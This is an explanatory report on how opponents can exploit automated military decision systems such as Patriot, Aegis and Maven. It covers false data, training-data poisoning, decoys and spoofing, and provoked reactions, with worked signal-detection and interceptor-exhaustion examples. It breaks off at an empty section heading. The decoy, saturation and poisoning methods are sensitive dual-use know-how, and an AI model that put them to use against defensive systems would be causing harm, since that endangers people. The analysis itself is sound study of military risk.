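# How Opponents Can Exploit Automated Military Decision Systems: False Data, Deceptive Signals and Provoked Reactions

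## Automated military decisions and three ways to exploit them

A military automated decision system is software that turns data into a judgement or an action, with or without a person approving it. Armed forces first relied on such systems to shoot down aircraft and missiles, where a delay of seconds matters. They now also use them to search imagery for targets, rank the targets found and propose how to strike them. Software that only informs or recommends, while a person formally decides, is called a decision support system.

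An opponent of a military that relies on this software can still bomb the radar or the command post, or it can leave the equipment running and try to control its output. There are three ways to do this: falsifying data, staging something that the software misreads, or provoking a reaction that hurts the side that reacts. Whether such attacks work in war is an empirical question. People who discuss them often also claim that the speed of machines makes them worse, and that a military culture of trusting technical outputs does too.

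### One track, from radar to launch

The whole sequence is easiest to see in air defence, because a single system can carry out every step from sensor to weapon. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes these steps for Patriot, the air and missile defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. Hawley is an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems.

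When an aircraft flies towards a Patriot battery, the radar picks up its reflection, and the software joins successive reflections into a track, a moving point with a position, speed and course. The software or an operator then labels the track friend, unknown or hostile, based on its position, speed and electronic signals, and on whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio challenge to which friendly aircraft should reply automatically. The software also classifies the type of object, since a ballistic missile leaves far less time to respond than an aircraft does. It then ranks the track against other tracks and presents it to the crew as a candidate for engagement. A missile is launched if somebody approves or if nobody objects, and the operator can still abort it in flight.

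Patriot can do nearly all of this by itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) finds its modes closely similar to those of Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne counterpart. At the lowest setting, a person identifies each track manually. At a higher setting, the software identifies and ranks the threats, but a person must fire. At the highest, the software fires on any track that meets set parameters unless a person stops it. Such automation is not unusual. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) records the automated features of twenty-eight air-defence systems.

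### Approval, veto and neither

Patriot has two engagement modes. If the operator does nothing, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and shoots in automatic mode.

Specialists call a person who must approve an action "in the loop" and a person who can only veto it "on the loop". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Pentagon's nearest equivalents are semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. Weapons with even less human control select and attack targets with no further human step once somebody has activated them. The Israeli Harpy drone, which hunts radar transmitters, arguably did this in the early 1990s.

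The level depends on both what a weapon can do and how a force uses it. The American arms company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly complete a whole mission by itself. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target.

Movement in the other direction, toward full automation, is more worrying because it can happen without anybody choosing it. A veto is useful only to the extent that the person holding it has time to use it and understands the situation. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, on the ground that shorter reviews can become rubber-stamping. The proposal exempts time-critical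 defensive systems, whose crews have the least time. Hawley adds that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. In practice, the third level is therefore any engagement that ends before a person could have understood it and stopped it, whatever its official category.

### Fixed rules, trained models and language models

Engineers wrote Patriot's logic as explicit rules, which Hawley calls "brittle" because they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Part of the problem was that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and misidentification is much more likely.

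Decision support systems began similarly, running on intricate decision trees in the 1970s, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues' *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Developers have since moved towards models that learn patterns from large sets of examples. The image classifiers in Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, learned from millions of labelled images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). They put yellow boxes around possible targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a separate tool recommends a weapon for each target.

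A trained model can handle more variety than engineers could write rules for, but it becomes less reliable when inputs differ from its training examples. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with software that finds flooded buildings in overhead pictures. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. An opponent can try to create this kind of mismatch deliberately.

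Language models, which process and generate text, cover more of the sequence. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a tool that combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images and civilians' social-media posts into a ranked target list, with a confidence level and sources for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the tool produces a new plan using aircraft already nearby and warns that their munition has a larger blast radius. A commander and a military lawyer then assess the plan. Such a tool would receive information about our aircraft as one item among many, perhaps as a radar summary alongside an intercepted message about its mission.

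| Step | Fixed rules (Patriot, Aegis) | Trained models (Maven's image analysis) | Language-model tools for analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar software forms tracks | Vision models find objects in imagery | Software gathers intercepts, images and posts |
| Classification | Rules on position, speed, IFF and emissions | Patterns learned from labelled images | Combined assessment with sources and a confidence level |
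| Threat ranking | Set parameters | Depends on the surrounding software | Ranked target list |
| Recommendation | Alert to engage | Proposed weapon for each target | Strike options with estimates of civilian harm |
| Approval | Operator, or nobody in automatic mode | A person | Analyst, commander and lawyer |
| Firing | The system itself | A separate weapon | A separate weapon |

Probasco and colleagues worry about the range of tasks that language-model tools can perform. In early demonstrations, one assistant identified enemy units, analysed intelligence and sent commands to a vehicle. The researchers doubt that anyone can test all of those tasks properly, and they expect people to use such a tool in ways its makers did not test.

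### Maven Smart System in 2026

Maven began in 2017 as a project to label objects in drone footage. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, built the current platform, which draws on more than 150 sources. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the order, also reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

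The number of people with access to the Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official there credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. More than 2,000 of the strikes came in the first 96 hours, or about one every three minutes, according to defence officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The same officials said Maven takes in about six million pages of text a day. The whole Marine Corps has had access since October. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes Maven's spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting, so a false entry could now mislead a supply officer as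 well as a targeting cell.

These figures are counts of targets from officials who favour the system, and they don't include an error rate. The head of the agency that then oversaw Maven said it could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, Tom's Hardware reports. If twenty people had to check them all, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

Maven is the largest visible example of a wider military adoption of AI. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, and when congressional auditors surveyed officials on ten of them, six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Russia, China and Israel are also adopting decision support systems (Probasco and Bresnick, *The Data Is the Target*, 2026).

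### Three routes to the same track

*Data manipulation* means altering the stored, transmitted or training data on which a system relies. Suppose now that the aircraft approaching the battery is a friendly transport, and that the battery's software holds a map of the corridors reserved for friendly flights. If an intruder shifts a corridor in that file, the transport appears to be outside it and looks hostile, even though the radar and the rules are working perfectly. If the system uses a trained classifier, an opponent could tamper with it months earlier by adding false examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning. The finished model would then misidentify the kind of aircraft the opponent had chosen.

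A *deceptive signal* is something staged in the world that a working sensor detects but the system misinterprets. The approaching object is now a cheap drone that imitates the speed, course and radio emissions of a strike aircraft, and the stored data is unaltered. This kind of decoy is meant to cause a false positive, an alarm with no real target. Spoofing, or sending signals that a receiver accepts as genuine, can also cause a false negative, a real target with no alarm, as when a hostile aircraft gives a convincing IFF reply. For a language-model tool, the staged signal could be text, such as invented social-media posts about troop movements. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make much the same distinction between corrupted training data and misleading inputs during operations.

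In a *provoked response*, the opponent triggers a reaction because the reaction itself is useful. The drone may not need a disguise. If the battery fires, it uses up a costly interceptor and reveals its position. If the drone was flying along a border during a crisis, firing may also give the opponent a pretext. The methods can overlap, since a deceptive signal can provoke a response, but a provocation can succeed even when the system has identified everything correctly.

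All three routes leave the system running and producing outputs that somebody may act on. Jamming instead floods a receiver with noise so that it picks up little or nothing useful, and the crew can often tell that something is wrong. Breaking into a computer merely to disable it has a similar result. However, an intruder who edits a target file is manipulating data, and a transmitter that puts false tracks on a radar screen is sending deceptive signals, even if the military classifies both as cyber or electronic warfare.

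### What would count as proof

In a complete case of exploitation, an opponent deliberately gives the system a hostile input, the input causes a wrong output, and the output causes a harmful action. Failure to act counts as a harmful action too, since an air defense battery that lets a bomber through can do its own side as much harm as one that shoots down a friendly aircraft.

A provoked response can be wrong even when the system classifies its target correctly. If a battery correctly identifies a cheap drone and fires, the decision to fire is wrong only if the defenders would have held back had they known what the opponent wanted. That is hard for outsiders to establish, so provocation will usually be harder to prove than deception.

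Most evidence covers only one or two links in the chain from an opponent's deception to a harmful result. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer who did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode ordered the launchers to ready status, and one of them fired. The missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot, as Hawley recounts. No enemy was involved, so the case shows that a false track can lead to a death but not whether an opponent could create one on purpose at a useful moment.

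More recently, US forces almost boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system, using signals intelligence and open sources, led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. In the version of their article carried by Homeland Security News Wire, Probasco and Bresnick present this as a danger of mixing data sources and mention no planted data. In laboratory attacks, by contrast, researchers usually create the hostile input and record the wrong output, but nobody fires a weapon as a result.

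An army that has been fooled by a false track has reason to hide it, and an attacker whose trick works has reason to keep it secret. The shortage of complete public cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, though it is no evidence that they do.

### Speed and trust

The claim about machine speed is that automation leaves people less time to catch a falsehood before it does harm. The claim would be weaker if people with ample time acted on the same false input just as often, or if fast systems caught falsehoods that slower staffs missed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon expects in its revised targeting doctrine that AI will quickly compare data from several platforms to check whether the information is true. Slowness is also risky. Hawley, despite the criticism of Patriot, accepts that a mass missile attack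 could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot.

The claim about culture is that some organisations make a habit of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence should outweigh it. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis work in much the same way, so the two services offer a natural comparison. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, while the Navy had several sailors work on identifying each Aegis track and taught them that IFF equipment can fail. The claim would be doubtful if sceptical crews fell for the same hostile inputs as often as trusting ones, or if distrust did comparable damage.

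Distrust of automated systems has also done harm. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military one descending. More trust in the system would have helped. Trusting technical outputs therefore does not always make things worse, but it is dangerous when the output is false, as a deceiver intends it to be.

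The effects of speed and trust are also hard to separate. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that Patriot units went to Iraq expecting heavy missile attack. Responding fast enough meant letting the batteries run with some autonomy, which required crews to trust the automation. We therefore cannot tell from an accident under those conditions whether speed or trust was responsible. Distinguishing them requires evidence from settings where one varies and the other stays constant.

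## Theory of deception: thresholds, false alarms and decoys

Signal detection theory is the mathematics of deciding whether something is present when the evidence is ambiguous. It grew out of radar research, and its rule for setting the best threshold dates from a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the problem with an eye test. High pressure in the eye suggests glaucoma, but in its example healthy eyes measure anywhere from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 30 could come from either. A doctor who lowers the threshold for diagnosis misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect. Only better evidence, with less overlap between the two groups, reduces both errors at once.

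For an air-defence battery, the reading is everything the sensors report about a track. Let p be the prior chance that the track is a real target, before anyone looks at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting this evidence from a real target, divided by the chance of getting it from something harmless. The battery should act when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

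Firing at a harmless object is a false alarm, and holding fire on a real target is a miss. The battery should therefore fire when the chance of a real target times the loss from a miss exceeds the chance of a harmless object times the loss from a false alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a real target given the evidence are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so rearranging the inequality gives the formula. Swets and colleagues use a fuller version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions.

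Suppose one track in 100 is hostile and a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold is then 99/50, or about 2, and firing at that threshold is the right decision even though the chance that the track is hostile is only 2%. A defender who greatly fears a miss will rationally shoot at things that are almost certainly harmless, which helps an opponent who wants to draw fire.

### Evidence, prior and costs

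An opponent can change every term in the formula. The likelihood ratio falls towards 1 as decoys look more like targets, or as targets look more like the background. Missile defence specialists call the task of telling targets from decoys "discrimination". JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, defines it as distinguishing lethal warheads in mid-flight from the decoys and debris that travel with them (quoted in Aftergood, 2016, *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)*).

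*A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness* (Wilkening, 2000) calculates how well a defence must perform to have a given chance of letting no warhead through. In the model, a threshold on a measurable feature, such as heat or radar reflection, only partially separates warheads from decoys because their readings overlap. Measurement errors from the defender's own equipment spread out the readings from both kinds of object and so increase the overlap, according to *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense* (Weiner and Rocklin).

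An opponent can lower the actual prior chance that a track is a target by filling the sky with harmless objects, or lower only the defender's estimate of it with repeated false alarms or routine exercises. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, cites security lore, already in print in 1948, that advises tackling an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Raising the estimate helps an opponent who wants the defender to fire. If false intelligence persuades a battery that one track in 10 is hostile rather than one in 100, the odds against a track being hostile, (1 − p)/p, drop from 99 to 9, and evidence only one-eleventh as strong is enough to justify firing.

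An opponent can also distort how serious each kind of error seems. If a crew believes that airliners are nearby, a false alarm looks disastrous and the threshold goes up. A rumour that one missile in the next salvo carries a nuclear warhead makes a miss look disastrous and lowers the threshold. According to *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, people make such estimates without necessarily being aware of it.

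Software may not re-estimate anything during an attack, and an opponent can discover a fixed threshold. Jacob Simpson, writing in 2020 on the Australian defence website The Forge, imagines a warning system that treats a sudden rise in daily transport flights as a sign of attack. An opponent who knew the alarm level could keep flights just below it. If the system learned continuously, the opponent could instead feed it false patterns until it classed abnormal activity as normal.

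### A detector that expects no opponent

The basic formula assumes that no opponent has manipulated the evidence. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, add an attacker who intercepts each message before it reaches the detector, knows whether its source is hostile, and can rewrite it. The detector maximises its detection rate subject to a limit on false alarms. The attacker wants to lower the detection rate but incurs a penalty for rewriting, because messages that differ too much from the usual pattern can reveal the attack.

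If the detector is unaware of the attacker, the result depends on the weight of the penalty, λ. Solving the attacker's problem shows that a detection rate D falls to

D·e^(−1/λ) / (D·e^(−1/λ) + 1 − D)

A detector that normally catches 95% of hostile messages catches 87% when λ is 1 and 11% when λ is 0.2. If rewriting carries no penalty, it catches none. A detector that anticipates manipulation does better than one that doesn't, but still worse than it would with no attacker. Hu and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything about the detector. Few real opponents do, so these losses are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

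*Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) models an attacker who can also tamper with harmless signals. A defender who must keep false alarms below a set limit can then flag a signal only if the attacker could not plausibly have produced it by altering a harmless one. This lets more real targets through. The attacker gains this advantage by being active when no target is present, regardless of which harmless signals it alters.

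### Fifty decoys among a thousand objects

Suppose a sensor watches 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. It detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. On average, it raises 9.5 true alarms and 19.8 false ones, so only about 32% of alarms are real. Most alarms are false, even with a 2% error rate, because harmless objects outnumber targets by 99 to 1.

Axelsson found a more extreme form of the same effect in computer security. In a hypothetical network that logs a million records a day, two intrusions might affect 20 of them. Even a detector that caught all 20 would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day if it wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

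Now an opponent adds 50 decoys, each of which the sensor mistakes for a target 80% of the time. They cause 40 more false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real falls to about 14%. The sensor still detects targets as well as before, but its operators must check seven alarms, rather than three, to find one target.

The defender can keep responding to every alarm and waste most of its effort on decoys, or require stronger evidence and miss real attacks. If readings from harmless objects, decoys and targets follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that cuts decoy alarms from 40 to about 20 also cuts detected targets from 9.5 to 7. Ordinary false alarms almost disappear, but only about a quarter of the remaining alarms come from real targets.

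The better choice depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is four times as harmful, responding to everything does as much harm as 62 false alarms, the stricter threshold as much as 32, and switching the sensor off as much as 40. The defender should therefore use the stricter threshold and accept that three targets in ten will get through. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the lenient threshold does less harm than the stricter one, but the defender has to chase decoys, so the opponent gains in both cases.

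Human operators may not choose so carefully. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Military crews might tolerate more false alarms, since a miss could kill them, but the sensor in this example had passed the point where most operators in that research lost trust before the first decoy arrived.

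### Running out of interceptors

Decoys can also use up a defender's limited supply of interceptors. Suppose 20 real attackers approach a site with 30 interceptors, each of which can engage one object. The defender engages all 20 and has 10 interceptors left. If 40 indistinguishable decoys accompany the attackers, the defender can engage only half of the 60 objects, so on average 10 real attackers go unengaged. In general, with R real attackers, D decoys and N interceptors, the expected number of unengaged attackers is R × (1 − N/(R + D)) whenever the objects outnumber the interceptors.

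The first 10 decoys help the attacker in practice because they use up the spare interceptors, which the defender needs since interceptors sometimes miss. The formula gives these decoys no effect because it ignores misses. If each interceptor succeeds 80% of the time and the defender uses the 10 spares for second shots, an average of 2.4 of the 20 attackers survive. Adding 10 decoys leaves no interceptors for second shots and raises the average number of surviving attackers to 4. With 40 decoys, it rises to 12.

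Adding more decoys brings diminishing returns. Doubling their number from 40 to 80 raises the number of real attackers left unengaged only from 10 to 14. Even partial discrimination helps the defender, since safely dismissing half of the 40 decoys would cut that number from 10 to 5.

Decoys pay when they cost the attacker less than they gain:

number of decoys × cost of each < (extra attackers that get through × value of each) + (extra interceptors fired × cost of each)

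This assumes that the attacker counts the defender's spending as a gain. If interceptors are plentiful and nothing gets through, each decoy draws one interceptor and is worth sending if it costs less than that interceptor. Decoys also have to be better value than more real attackers. In the example, the attacker could have got the same 10 past the defence unengaged by sending 20 extra real attackers instead of 40 decoys, so decoys are better value only if each costs less than half as much as a real attacker.

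An attacker deciding whether to use decoys has to consider any warheads they would displace, as well as what they cost to build. The dissertation *Computational methods for decoy discrimination and optimal targeting in ballistic missile defense* mainly works out how a defender should distribute interceptors over a mixed cloud of warheads and decoys, but it also considers the attacker's side of the problem under limits on weight or volume.

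### Five judges with the same weakness

Asking several judges gives more protection against decoys if the judges make their errors independently. Suppose a decoy fools any one judge 30% of the time, and five judges decide by majority vote, so the decoy must fool at least three. If their errors are independent, this happens about 16% of the time. If the five are copies of one model looking at the same image, they all give the same answer, so the decoy still succeeds 30% of the time and their agreement is no extra evidence that they are right.

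Even when judges are independent, adding more of them makes a majority vote more accurate only if each is right more than half the time. If a decoy fools each judge 60% of the time, it fools a majority of five 68% of the time. An opponent who obtains a copy of the model can also search for a decoy that fools it every time, and that decoy will fool every other copy.

People judge independently only if they have different evidence, or at least different ways of interpreting the same evidence, and reach their conclusions before discussing them. Five analysts who trained on the same examples, follow the same doctrine or read the same software summary share the mistakes it contains, and five officers who hear their commander's opinion before giving their own share the commander's mistakes.

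Several sources that rely on the same evidence can also inflate confidence. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice artificially doubles its impact on the final estimate. Suppose an intercepted message is five times as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not, and the prior chance of attack is 1%. One report of the message raises the chance to about 5%. If an opponent plants a single such message, three agencies each report it, and the software treats the reports as independent, the estimate rises to about 56%.

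### Signals, indices and reflexive control

These calculations do not show which kinds of evidence an opponent can fake, a question the American political scientist Robert Jervis addressed in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that Jervis separated signals, which are easy to send, from indices, which would take too much effort or resources to fake or are too integral to an actor. A diplomatic assurance is a signal. In air defence, an electronic message identifying its sender as a friendly aircraft is closer to a signal, while the heat of a large engine is closer to an index.

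Jervis also studied the manipulation of indices, which is how a good decoy works. Suppose 90% of strike aircraft have some feature and only 1% of other objects do. The likelihood ratio is 90, and a defender would be right to rely on the feature. If an opponent learns to give it to a third of the other objects, the ratio drops below 3. Military software is especially vulnerable to this because once its designers choose an index, the opponent knows what is worth faking.

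Soviet theorists approached the problem from the deceiver's side. According to the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator, the mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre coined the term reflexive control in 1965. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, defines it as giving an opponent specially prepared information so that the opponent voluntarily makes the decision the controller wants. The opponent uses a "filter" of concepts, knowledge and experience to sort true information from false, and the controller looks for the filter's weak link. Thomas applies the idea of a filter to computers as well as people.

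Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian theorist, ranked opponents by how far they model each other. A side that ignores the other's behaviour has a reflex of zero. A side that predicts its opponent but assumes the opponent is not predicting it has a reflex of one, and a side that takes the opponent's predictions into account has a reflex of two. By this measure, Hu and colleagues' unaware detector has a reflex of zero.

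Major General M. D. Ionov described four groups of methods: applying pressure by force, presenting false information, influencing the opponent's decision-making algorithm, and changing the time available to decide. Several of the methods listed by Colonel S. A. Komov correspond to terms in the formula or to the interceptor problem. "Pacification" means passing off preparations for an attack as a planned exercise, which lowers the opponent's estimate of p. "Exhaustion" means making the opponent carry out useless operations, as decoys do to interceptors. "Provocation" means inducing the opponent to take an action that benefits the provoker.

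There is much less evidence that reflexive control works than there is theory about it. Thomas recounts how the Soviet Union paraded fake intercontinental missiles with huge warheads before foreign attachés and planted supporting evidence for investigators to find. The Soviets wanted to exaggerate their strength and lead Western scientists into dead-end research, but Thomas does not say how much time or money anyone wasted.

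Thomas's other main example is from Moscow in October 1993, when opponents of President Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building. The security services reportedly broadcast a fake conversation about storming it. Within minutes, two leaders of the occupation urged the crowd to seize a television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them. The timing suggests that the broadcast provoked them, but they might have urged this anyway. The theory also hasn't protected Russia from its own errors. Wadenstrom points out in *When Russia Deceived Itself* that Russia invaded Ukraine on the basis of a badly distorted picture, despite its long tradition of manipulating its opponents' decisions.

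Leonenko saw that computers could help either the deceiver or the target. A computer might expose a ruse by processing data quickly and accurately, or miss one because it lacks human intuition.

### The case that AI favours the deceiver

RAND researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that AI could help those who hide at least as much as those who search. Many strategists, however, expected better sensors and computers to end concealment. Lin (2025) collects several recent examples of this view in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, including Rose Gottemoeller's concern that constant surveillance and data analysis will expose mobile missiles and submarines.

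Their main reason is that the deceiver has better data than the searcher. A military can measure its own vehicles, radios and habits as thoroughly as it likes and train a model on the results, while the searcher has only partial, noisy and possibly false observations of them. Software that detects fakes has the same problem, because it needs genuine examples for comparison, and the deceiver can withhold them or mix fakes into its real radio traffic.

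Geist and Blumenthal also explain why deception did not dominate warfare long ago. Planners used to improvise it, it took resources from direct attack, and it could be worse than useless if the enemy saw through it. Machine learning can make the planning systematic. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces fakes while another is trained to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. The technique is best known for producing faces of people who do not exist, but it could also produce the sensor signature of a missile launcher. Geist and Blumenthal call an automated deception planner a "fog of war machine". Such a machine could hide a force without convincing the enemy of anything in particular, by producing data that neither people nor software can interpret.

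They also see an opening in the software that combines reports from many sensors, because it has to rely on assumptions and approximations that an opponent might exploit. Geist develops this point in a later book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Lin reviews. Extra data rule out some false pictures of the battlefield, but they also increase the computation needed, sometimes faster than anyone can add computing power. If the data are unreliable, the searcher also needs a theory of which data to ignore, and that theory cannot come from the data alone.

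In 2019 this was largely a forecast. Corn (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, writes that militaries are now rapidly developing and using generative AI for deception, including false radar, heat and sound signatures intended for other machines. This supports the prediction about tools but does not establish that searchers are losing, because their software has also improved.

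Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes Geist's view that deception could keep nuclear deterrence intact by preventing an enemy from finding every weapon. But Geist and Blumenthal worry about a "deception-dominant world", in which states feel permanently insecure because they know they may be deceived.

### More sensors and learning from mistakes

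Defenders have two good responses: adding sensors that the decoy was not built to fool, and studying the decoys they expose. The table applies both responses to the 1,000 objects and 50 decoys. The two-sensor figures are based on the assumptions that an alarm requires both sensors to agree, that the second sensor performs as well as the first on ordinary objects, and that their errors are independent.

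| Situation | Targets detected | Decoy alarms | Other false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, one sensor | 9.5 | 0 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 50 decoys, one sensor | 9.5 | 40 | 19.8 | 14% |
| The sensor learns, and decoys fool it 20% of the time | 9.5 | 10 | 19.8 | 24% |
| Second sensor, which decoys fool 80% of the time | 9.0 | 32 | 0.4 | 22% |
| Second sensor, which decoys fool 10% of the time | 9.0 | 4 | 0.4 | 67% |

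A second sensor with the same weakness removes nearly all the ordinary false alarms but only a fifth of the decoy alarms, so a test without decoys would make the pair look far better than it is. A second sensor that decoys rarely fool removes most of the decoy alarms too. It also forces the opponent to build decoys that imitate the target's heat, shape and movement as well as its radar reflection, which makes them more expensive, and they may not be worth building.

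Geist's point about computation is also less damaging than it seems. Lin observes that the most severe results apply to the worst possible battlefield, and that many real situations may be easier. An approximate answer takes far less computation and may be enough for a commander if the assumptions behind it are sound.

Learning depends on how often the two sides meet. Simpson concedes that a system misled at the start of a war will adjust to the opponent's real behaviour, so the deceiver's early advantage fades. That is plausible for drones that arrive every night and leave wreckage to examine, but much less so for a nuclear missile attack, where the defence has to work the first time (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2000).

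Tests have offered little practice against such an attack. A working paper by the Union of Concerned Scientists found that in the eighth flight test of the US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, as in earlier ones, the defence depended on knowing in detail beforehand how every object would look. The Union's *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests* (2019) reports that none of the system's 18 intercept tests through 2018 included realistic decoys.

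The opponent can also learn. One technique in the 2000 report is anti-simulation, in which the attacker disguises the warhead as a decoy instead of making a decoy look like a warhead. It works best against a defence that has become confident about which objects to ignore.

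## Theory of provoked reactions: speed, feedback and escalation

Better sensors and more practice help a defender against deception, but they help much less when the opponent only wants the defender to react. Suppose a battery fires at anything that crosses a certain line above a certain speed. Anyone who can send an object across the line that fast, disguised or not, can choose when the battery fires.

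Software is usually easier to predict than people. Crews differ in experience and nerve, but a trigger that works on one copy of a program will probably work on the others. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, raised a related worry about malfunctions in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he warns that a faulty weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until its magazine was empty, and that every weapon of the same type might do so at once.

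### What the provoker gains

An opponent may provoke a reaction to find the defender. A hidden radar gives away its position when it transmits, and a launcher does so when it fires, so the provocation works even if the interceptor hits its target. More checking may not help, since the crew might have to switch on the radar to do it.

An opponent may also provoke reactions to exhaust the defender's interceptors, which decoys can use up, or its readiness. The American economist Thomas Schelling described the loss of readiness in *Arms and Influence*, a book excerpted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win* (2026). If bombers take off on a warning and then turn back, they land with tired crews and little fuel, less ready for war than if they had stayed on the ground. Schelling also noted that Israel could not keep its reserves mobilised for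 long, because they included most of its able-bodied workers. An opponent could therefore do real harm merely by repeatedly appearing to prepare an attack.

To provoke a strike on the wrong party, the opponent has to mislead the defender about who acted. The defender may know that a missile hit its radar but misidentify who fired it. Checks help only if they cover who fired the missile as well as the missile itself.

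A provoker can make its victim look like the aggressor only if an audience sees the reaction but misses or disbelieves the provocation. Provocation can also bring a military advantage. Schelling points out that where geography strongly favours the defender, even an aggressor would want to goad its enemy into attacking first.

### Less time to check

Suppose the time needed to check a suspicious track follows an exponential distribution, a standard model of waiting times, with a mean of 60 seconds. The chance that the check finishes within t seconds is then 1 − e^(−t/60). The last column of the table is for an opponent who stages five separate provocations.

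| Time before the system acts | Check finishes in time | At least one of five provocations goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 99% | 3% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 90% |
| 5 seconds | 8% | Almost certain |

An opponent who can afford to fail several times gains more from the defender's haste than the middle column suggests.

The model leaves out automated checks, which may be fast. Only the ratio of available time to average checking time matters, so a check that averages one second finishes within five seconds 99% of the time. Such a check protects the defender only if it uses evidence that the opponent has not also falsified. The model also assumes that a finished check gives the right answer, and that the opponent's provocations take no longer to resolve than ordinary tracks, although a competent opponent would choose provocations that take longer. A human check also usually has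 some minimum length, such as the time to make a telephone call, so 8% is probably too high.

If time runs out before a check is finished, the system's default determines what happens. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode holds fire by default, so an unfinished check lets a real attacker through rather than causing a mistaken launch.

The deadline depends largely on how vulnerable the defender is. In 1957 an American government panel wanted nuclear bombers ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes of a warning, and by October up to a third of the force was on 15-minute alert, according to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019). Fifteen minutes is plenty for a one-minute check, but if confirming an attack takes ten minutes on average, the model gives only a 78% chance of finishing in time.

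A government that receives an ambiguous warning faces what Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, called an "awful choice". It can react at once and risk starting a war over a false alarm, or wait and risk losing its weapons if the alarm is real. Schelling wanted forces that could survive an attack, so that a government didn't have to hurry. By this reasoning, keeping some bombers constantly in the air might cause more accidents but still make accidental war less likely, because nobody would have to respond to an ambiguous warning within minutes.

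### Two systems that react to each other

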